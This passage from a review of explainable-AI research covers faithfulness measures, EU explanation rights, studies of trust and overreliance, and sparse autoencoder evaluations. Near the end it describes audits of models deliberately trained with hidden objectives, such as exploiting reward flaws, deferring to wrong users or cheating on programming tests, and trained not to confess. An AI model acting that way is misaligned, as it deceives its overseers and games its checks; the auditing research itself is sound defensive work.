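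Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would give no weight to either factor when each is enough to trigger the penalty, as with the applicant who had both missed a payment and gone bankrupt. Dividing the joint effect also has a rationale, because it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley value has to explain why fair shares should determine which factors it tells the applicant about. They don't offer a rule to replace it.

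### Whether conflicting measures make faithfulness unusable

Some researchers draw harsher conclusions from the conflicts. One study, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, found some of the measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In another, researchers doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal, at least for graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule.

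The conflicts alone don't justify this conclusion. Top speed and average speed over a journey can rank two cars differently, but speed is still a usable concept, and a buyer can decide which figure matters. Similarly, if a lender's notice is meant to help applicants improve, the lender can prefer a measure that tests what would have happened with better inputs.

However, the purpose can't justify a measure that fails at its own task. When removal produces files unlike the training data, comprehensiveness will mislead even someone with good reason to want it. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such faults affect evaluations, and that testing whether a measure is reliable is separate from justifying its use. Their proposal therefore complements the tests with known answers but can't replace them.

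The credit case is also only a partial success. The notices have a legal purpose and official guidance, which most explanations lack. Even so, Shanklin and colleagues examined only the choice of comparisons. They found good support for one part of that choice, left the other part open, and deferred the favourable response and the method of combining results to future work. An engineer who wants an explanation to "understand the model" has much less guidance.

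Developers may also choose a purpose to justify a favorable result. A lender could calculate all eight measures, find the one on which its method does best, and then describe a purpose that fits. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices, which would help outsiders object. Requiring evaluators to make those choices before seeing the results would help more. With those precautions, researchers can rank methods for a stated purpose, model and type of data, but they don't yet have good grounds for a general ranking.

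### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 made this right applicable from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so it is less clear how much people can rely on the right in the meantime.

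In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted an older right in the EU's data protection law (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be.

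Neither Article 86 nor the judgment sets a measure of faithfulness or a minimum score for explanations. The words "actually applied" do rule out a plausible story about a procedure that the company didn't use, much as the US rules do. The court's suggestion about different data also involves a claim that a company can check by running the model again on a changed file. A list of Shapley values would not in general support that claim. "Main elements" in Article 86 is as open to interpretation as "principal reasons" in the US rules, and a lender would still have to decide whether two interacting factors count as main elements.

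## Whether explanations help people trust AI when they should

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. If a lender gives its loan officers accurate explanations of a model's recommendations, the officers may trust the model more, follow more of its recommendations or make fewer mistakes, and any of these can happen without the others. Trust here means the feeling people report, usually on a questionnaire, which is different from how much they rely on the model and how accurate their final decisions are. A rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in another.

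### Felt trust

The largest pooled estimate for felt trust comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring that correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with explainability. In a typical survey with this correlation, someone in the upper half for explainability would have about a 56% chance of being in the upper half for trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

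The results varied a good deal across studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a similar new study could be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.4. This is unsurprising, since explainability meant SHAP or LIME in some studies, a readable model in others, and an interactive dashboard or a written account in still others.

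This correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and a person who likes a lender's app may rate it highly for both clarity and trustworthiness. A careful developer may also produce both an accurate model and clear explanations, and people could be trusting the model because it is accurate. Or people who already trust a system may read its explanations more patiently and find them clearer. Each of these would produce a positive correlation even if explanations had no effect on trust.

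The correlation also doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Atf and Lewis deliberately combined trust that developers instil by presenting selected information with trust that people form after seeing everything relevant. Explanations that win trust by leaving things out would therefore strengthen the correlation as much as honest ones would.

An experiment can show whether explanations affect trust by controlling who sees them and when. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the output of standard explanation methods, such as a SHAP chart for a patient's risk of death or a heat map for a faulty circuit board. Each person saw seven of these pictures twice, once alone and once with a written description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model being explained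 worked and one about trusting its prediction.

| Average rating | Picture alone | Picture with text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Trust rose by 0.26 points after the analysis adjusted for the order of presentation and other differences. It rose most among people whose sense of understanding grew the most, and hardly at all among those whose sense of understanding didn't change. An earlier experiment with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

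The researchers measured only whether people felt they understood the models, so the results don't show that the texts improved actual understanding. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding. They also didn't vary understanding separately from the text, so they can't tell whether understanding made people trust the predictions or a confident tone raised both ratings.

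The texts also contained reasons for trust that had nothing to do with how the models worked. The researchers had told the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its text about the circuit board ended with an earlier study's finding that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gave readers good reason to give a higher rating without understanding the model any better. Perceived understanding rose the most in the circuit board case, by 0.53 points.

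Participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers didn't compare right predictions with wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence that fluent text can make people feel more trust, but it can't show whether trust rose where it should have. This matters because *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that persuasive explanations of wrong answers kept people's trust nearly as high as honest explanations did.

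### Following right and wrong advice

Studies of reliance have to separate an explanation that makes people more discerning from one that makes them more obedient. Suppose people have to choose between two answers. Without explanations they follow the AI's advice 60% of the time, and with explanations 80% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. The explanations haven't helped them tell good advice from bad, yet their accuracy can rise, stay the same or fall:

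| How often the AI is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 57% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 38% |

The top row uses the AI's accuracy from an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which participants had to spot deceptive text. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports that the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Explanations raised people's accuracy by making them accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Because the AI was so much more accurate, anything that made people defer to it would have raised their accuracy, as in the fake-review experiment.

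In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues used law school admission test questions and reviews of books and beer, and also found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

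For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues chose a task on which people and the AI would do about equally well. Participants saw eight facts about a person from census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. This helped them trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right. The researchers also tested explanations of single predictions, which had no perceivable effect of this kind. In theory, the explanations should have helped, because when the AI is unsure, no input should stand out as a strong reason, which people could take as a warning. Perhaps participants didn't notice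 this pattern or didn't know what it meant, whereas "6 times out of 10" needs no interpretation.

Even the confidence scores were not enough to improve final decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of the cases where it is confident and 60% of the cases where it isn't. A loan officer who follows it in the first group and uses her own judgement in the second has calibrated her reliance well, but she makes fewer mistakes than if she always followed the AI only if she is right more than 60% of the time in the second group. If the files that are hard for the AI are just as hard for her, she gains nothing by deciding them herself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

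### When the AI is wrong half the time

In a 2026 experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*) had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. The model advising them was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until its advice was right only half the time, which gave participants many chances to resist bad advice. About half the participants also saw SHAP values for each prediction.

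Over twelve decisions, the average participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. Participants therefore made about 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average after seeing the AI's advice. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations switched to a wrong answer about 0.29 more times than people who did not, and to a right answer about 0.08 more times. With 200 participants, differences this small could be due to chance.

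Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from participants' ratings of the AI. In their view, transparency helps people catch errors but also makes them think the AI is competent and accountable, which makes them less careful. Participants who found the AI more transparent followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. They also rated it as more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice. But among people with the same beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice.

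This is plausible, but the researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, not how transparent, competent or responsible they thought the AI was. Participants also gave their ratings after making all twelve decisions, so someone who had given in to the AI several times might have called it competent to justify that. And the three ratings were strongly correlated, so the apparent benefit of transparency may be a suppressor effect, in which one rating statistically corrects for its overlap with the others. The experiment offers no good evidence that the explanations helped people resist wrong advice, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

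In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that giving people a readable model didn't help them catch its errors, possibly because the extra information distracted them. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which too much information about a system seemed to make people less aware of the situation and worse at their task.

Professional experience may not be enough protection either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased model, with or without explanations. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not reverse the decline. An explanation could in principle have exposed the bias, as one exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow, but a clinician has to recognise the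 bias while also thinking about a patient.

Some of the variation may come from differences between the people who read the explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had made loan or hiring decisions with an AI. Some saw how each fact had counted in their particular case, and others saw more general rules or summaries of the model. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the case-specific explanations seemed to make people who dislike effortful thinking copy it less, and people who enjoy such thinking copy it more. This result is tentative because it rests on 133 decisions, and the copying rates in the paper's text are hard to reconcile with its own table of results. The analysis also had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

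### Placebos, preferences and simplified tasks

If people follow an AI's advice more often after seeing an explanation, the cause may be the explanation's content or merely its presence. Only a comparison with a placebo explanation can distinguish the two. A written placebo might be "The model recommends approval because its analysis of the file supports approval", which looks like a reason but doesn't give one.

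The most informative design gives three groups the same advice, with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of what the method computed. In the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, LIME's highlighting beat random highlighting by only about 0.03.

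Researchers also need a separate comparison of how often the three groups accept wrong advice. If both the placebo and the real explanation make people accept more of it, people are responding to the appearance of a reason. If only the placebo does, something in the real explanation helps people reject wrong advice. The placebo also has to be believable. If its highlighting is obviously random, people may become suspicious of the AI, which would make the real explanation seem better than it is.

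A placebo text could have added much to the experiment by Truss and colleagues. Each of their texts covered six topics, including what the AI was for, what kind of picture the reader was seeing, how to read the colours and what that particular picture showed. A placebo could have kept the general parts and the confident tone but left out everything about the particular prediction. If trust had risen just as much, people would have been responding to something other than the reasons for the prediction.

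Asking people which explanation they prefer can't replace these comparisons, because people like simple and familiar explanations. An explanation that exposes errors may be unpleasant to use, because it keeps interrupting people who would rather just accept the advice.

A simplified task can mislead in a similar way. In many experiments, participants do a proxy task, using the explanation to predict the AI's output. Someone can be very good at this without being able to tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose a credit model rejects everyone from a certain postcode, and the explanations make this obvious. Participants would soon predict those rejections perfectly. But a loan officer has to decide who will repay, so she needs to disagree with the model when it rejects someone from that postcode who would. Learning to predict the model may even get her into the habit of judging applicants by the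 same rule.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues argue that neither people's performance on simplified tasks nor their stated preferences reliably predict how well they will decide with the AI's help. This weakens the case for testing explanations only at the middle level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, where people do a simplified task. A hospital can use such a test to discard explanations that nobody can follow, but it still has to find out how doctors use the rest when making decisions.

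### Accuracy across studies

The best summary of how explanations affect accuracy is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. Every experiment compared separate groups of participants on a classification task, such as judging whether something was true or false. Haag excluded proxy tasks, in which people predict the AI's output.

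To combine tasks of different difficulty, he expressed each result as a standardised difference,

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ is the average accuracy with explanations, M₂ is the average accuracy in the comparison group, s is the standard deviation of accuracy among participants, and J is a small correction for studies with few people. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, a difference of 0.10 means 1.5 points. The last column of the table uses this assumption to give an idea of the size of each effect.

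| Comparison | Standardised gain | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 7.8 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| The same, only studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk | 0.07 | 1.1 |

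People did much better with explained AI advice than on their own, but most of the improvement apparently came from the advice itself. Researchers who compare explained advice only with no advice will attribute the whole improvement to the explanations.

The gain over AI advice alone was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). It is no longer significant when the studies at high risk of bias are excluded (−0.01 to 0.15). Common problems included failing to describe how researchers assigned participants to groups and excluding eligible participants afterwards. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. But the pattern is what we would expect if careless methods made explanations look better than they are.

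The size of the gain matters more than whether it is just above or just below the threshold for significance. If the standard deviation is 15 points, even the upper end of the interval is an improvement of only about 2.4 points. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence against a large average benefit in tasks like these.

Four years earlier, Schemmer and colleagues had found almost the same thing in nine articles. Advice with explanations improved on no help by 0.59, but on advice alone by only 0.07, which was not significant. Tripling the number of articles has made the estimate more precise but not much larger. They also calculated that the true effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Explanations may therefore help considerably in some settings and do real harm in others, even if the average effect is near zero.

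Haag tested whether the type of explanation accounted for these differences. Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types could easily be due to chance. He suggests that success depends on whether an explanation fits the task. For example, working out what would have to change to reverse a prediction may help someone learn how a system behaves, but it is extra work for someone who has to classify a picture quickly. This interpretation is reasonable, but the meta-analysis didn't measure fit and so can't confirm it.

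Haag measured accuracy, not calibrated reliance, so even the small gain could have come from people following more advice from AI systems that were usually right. But some of the "advice alone" groups also saw the AI's confidence, which can help people decide when to follow it. This may have made explanations look less useful than they would compared with a bare recommendation. The meta-analysis also leaves out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one.

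### The cost of checking

The effort it takes to use an explanation may help explain these results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes people as weighing the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. On this account, overreliance is often a sensible way to save effort, and explanations reduce it only when they make checking the AI less work than doing the task.

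Suppose a loan officer needs 12 minutes to decide an application herself. A mistake is as bad for her as 40 minutes of extra work, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. For simplicity, assume her own decisions are always right and checking the model's answer always reveals any error. If she finds one, she decides the case herself.

| What the officer does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
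| Ignores the advice and decides herself | 12 |
| Checks it with an explanation that takes 10 minutes to use | 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 12.4 |
| Checks it with an explanation that takes 2 minutes to use | 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 |

Without an explanation, her cheapest option is to accept the advice unchecked, mistakes included. The slow explanation doesn't change this, so she ignores it, and an experiment would find that it had no effect. The quick one makes checking the cheapest option, and she stops accepting wrong advice. In general, checking pays when

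c + p·d < min(d, p·L),

where c is the cost of checking, d is the cost of doing the task unaided, p is the chance that the AI is wrong and L is the cost of a mistake.

The formula also predicts when explanations shouldn't matter. If the officer could decide the case in one minute, she would do it herself and wouldn't need an explanation. If a mistake had almost no consequences for her, she would accept the advice however good the explanation was. Many online experiments may fit this second case. In the income task, for instance, a right answer left participants only 7 cents better off than a wrong one, so they had little reason to study an explanation.

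Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which they could make harder to solve without making the explanation harder to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was easier than solving the maze. This fits the pattern Fok and Weld found across earlier experiments, in which people benefited from explanations that let them verify an answer.

However, the calculation depends on the officer knowing how often the model is wrong. If a fluent explanation convinces her that it is wrong only 5% of the time, she seems to lose an average of 2 minutes by accepting the advice and 2.6 by checking it, so she stops checking. In fact, she still loses an average of 8 minutes by accepting it. An explanation can therefore make errors easy to find while also making people trust the model too much to look for them. If so, a designer who has made checking quick should also tell people how often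 the model is wrong.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations help most reliably when they point to something the person can check directly. Factory inspection resembles the mazes in this way, because a heat map can direct a worker to one part of a circuit board, which the worker can then examine. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps improved experts' performance at factory inspection and medical imaging. Participants in the study by Truss and colleagues read that inspectors found 93% of defects with the heat maps and 82% without them, and took no longer. The worker doesn't have to trust the heat map, because checking a sound component that it wrongly highlights takes only a moment.

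A loan officer can't check in this way whether an applicant will repay. For such predictions, a tested confidence score may be more useful than a list of reasons, because it estimates how likely the prediction is to be right, which is what she most needs to know.

Inspectors and radiologists can also use a heat map because they know what a sound component or a tumour looks like. But the clinicians who used the biased model show that subject expertise doesn't guarantee that people will notice the problem.

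It is less clear whether explanations from language models help experts in the same way. Truss and colleagues mention a radiology study in which a language model's written explanations improved diagnoses. They say in one place that the study compared the explanations with no language model, and in another that it compared them with the model's standard output. Only the second comparison would show that the explanations helped, because in the first the model's advice alone could have improved the diagnoses.

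An explanation that people learn from also has to be right. Truss and colleagues cite work in which wrong explanations taught people faulty reasoning even though the AI's advice was correct, and people kept reasoning that way after they stopped working with the AI. A doctor who only wants help with today's scan can often catch a bad explanation by looking at the scan again. A trainee using the explanations to learn what to look for may not be able to, and will then repeat the mistake with patients when the AI isn't used.

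## Whether explanations of a language model's internals pass the tests

Some researchers expect explanations of a language model's internals to be better because they are about parts of the model that researchers can alter. To test a claim that an internal feature represents debt, a researcher can switch the feature off while the model assesses a loan file. If the claim is right, debt should then matter less to the answer, and strengthening the feature should make the model bring up debt where it isn't relevant. Unlike ROAR, which retrains the model, this tests the original.

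Altering a model's internals can put it into a state that never occurs in normal use. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a common safeguard called activation patching. They run the model on a second input and copy one part's activity from that run into the run on the first input, so the part only takes values that real inputs produce.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

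When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google). Labeling each number with a concept works badly because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by using a different direction for each concept, where a direction is a pattern across the whole list.

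A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts the list x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction dⱼ for each feature that is active:

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some designs limit the number of active features directly.

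Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. In their main comparison, about 160 features were active at a time. To name a feature after training, the researchers collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a short description. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.

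This score can be high even when a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to unpaid bills, but its label is "money". All the passages that activate it are about money and few random passages are, so the label predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly. The score also doesn't measure what the model does with the feature.

### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

An autoencoder can rebuild a model's activity well from the wrong features. Suppose a model represents debt as (1, 0) and income as (0, 1), and the two almost always occur together in the training texts, giving (1, 1). Training then favours a single merged feature pointing along (1, 1), because it rebuilds the activity perfectly for nearly every text with one active feature instead of the correct two.

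Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders can fail even when features occur independently. They generated lists of 100 numbers, making each list by adding about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on these lists, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to activate.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the lists but found almost none of the true directions. One came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and TopK found 43%.

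This isn't very surprising, because with 3,200 directions available for a list of 100 numbers, many different combinations of 20 add up to roughly the same list. Common features also dominate the total in the realistic version, where the frequencies the researchers chose imply that the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore score well while missing nearly all the rare features, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

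### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. This resembles the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps, but randomises parts of the explanation method instead of the model. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random starting values. Another does the same to the encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder's directions move during training but keeps them near their random starting values.

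The probing test picks the single feature that best signals a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies texts. The editing test tries to change one fact without disturbing others. For example, it transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. These are the results for one design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

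| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline also scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

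The conclusion about the scores is sound, but it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained autoencoders. The headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

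The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction that starts out unrelated to a true feature can meet this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can bring the baseline's directions much closer to true features than chance would.

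Its good editing score seems to depend partly on that room. It fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, and it was about 0.55 with completely fixed directions. Because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, an edit that did nothing should get about 0.5. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test could hardly have separated good features from bad ones there.

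The probing result is harder to dismiss. Random directions came within 0.03 of the trained ones, and with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each test.

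*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used random features to check a different kind of claim, that a model uses the concepts an autoencoder finds. The model was a small network that forecasts volatility from options prices, and the standard procedure found five stable families of concepts in it. When the researchers altered features, only one family by itself clearly changed the forecasts more than random features did. The autoencoder's features also contained information about other concepts, but there was no good evidence that the network used them.

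### The dispute over steering

If a feature represents a concept that the model uses, strengthening it should steer the model's writing towards that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero.

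They also used AUC to measure how well each method detected concepts in text. One of the simple baselines, difference in means, subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
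| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, automatic labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The comparison with prompting matters to someone who wants to control a model, but it is less relevant to whether the explanation is correct, because asking a model to write about debt doesn't explain its internals. Difference in means is a fairer comparison for sparse autoencoders because it also finds a direction inside the model, and it did better on both tests. However, it requires someone to have the concept in mind already and supply examples, while a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

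Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels account for at least part of the result. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well on detection, at 0.914.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that selecting and labelling features better can also improve steering. Their procedure measures the share of each text on which a feature is active and uses that share to predict the text's known labels. Each feature gets the label it predicts best, so it must be active on most texts with that label and few others. With features selected this way, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. This is a large improvement, since LoRA had scored far above difference in means.

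As Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge, their reply is only a partial rebuttal. Their autoencoders still fell short of prompting, though they consider that comparison somewhat unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. They also hold a feature at a fixed value, while Wu and colleagues added its direction to the model's activity, which could account for some of the difference. Above all, their procedure needs labelled data, so it gives up some of the autoencoder's advantage over difference in means. The results suggest that the autoencoders contained useful features but that automatic labelling often failed to identify them, so someone who relies on those labels to understand a model would still be misled.

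Besides steering, autoencoder features can be used to classify a model's internal activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this use when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training data. The features sometimes helped on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve its performance.

### A common benchmark

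Each of these papers chose its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives researchers shared models, tasks and scores, and keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. Its four tasks include arithmetic, science questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". One part of the benchmark compares ways of finding a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

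f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component's normal activity replaced. Suppose the whole model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the version with everything replaced has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers "Mary" by 3. Its faithfulness is 0.75.

A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might give "Mary" a 5-point lead, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Whether that is better than a faithfulness of 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that rewards circuits for performing well and one that penalises any departure from the whole model's behaviour. Both scores average over circuits of many sizes, so a method can't be made to look better by picking a favourable size.

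The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model represents a chosen concept. Researchers alter the proposed feature and check whether the output changes as it should. The best method learned from examples which directions carry the concept. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw activations. This agrees with AxBench, but both benchmarks test only concepts that researchers chose in advance, so they don't measure an autoencoder's ability to suggest new ones.

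MIB has at least given researchers a way to measure progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that used it. Entrants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. They also made substantial gains in locating concepts by using more flexible methods.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

An audit tests whether explanations help people discover something they didn't know about a model. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, then give it to investigators who don't know the objective. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded the model during training. This shows that such audits can succeed, but four teams are too few to separate each tool's contribution from the skill of the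 people using it. The teams also can't repeat the audit once they know the objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit with different tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

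With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that used the model's internals raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

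Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. With them, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But with the varied text openings, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

In another case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating.

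An audit's success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the features were right. A successful agent, for example, may have learned the answer by chatting with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their sparse autoencoders may also have been at a disadvantage because another group had trained them on the original model, without the hidden behaviours. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, an uncertainty that also affects planted tags in X-rays. For auditing a model now, the results favour varied questioning, supplemented by internal tools.

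### Swapping one concept for another

The strongest recent evidence for explanations of internals comes from a method that identifies directions by their effects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies this method, called the Jacobian lens, to Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that, on average across a thousand varied texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose directions are most active at any point.

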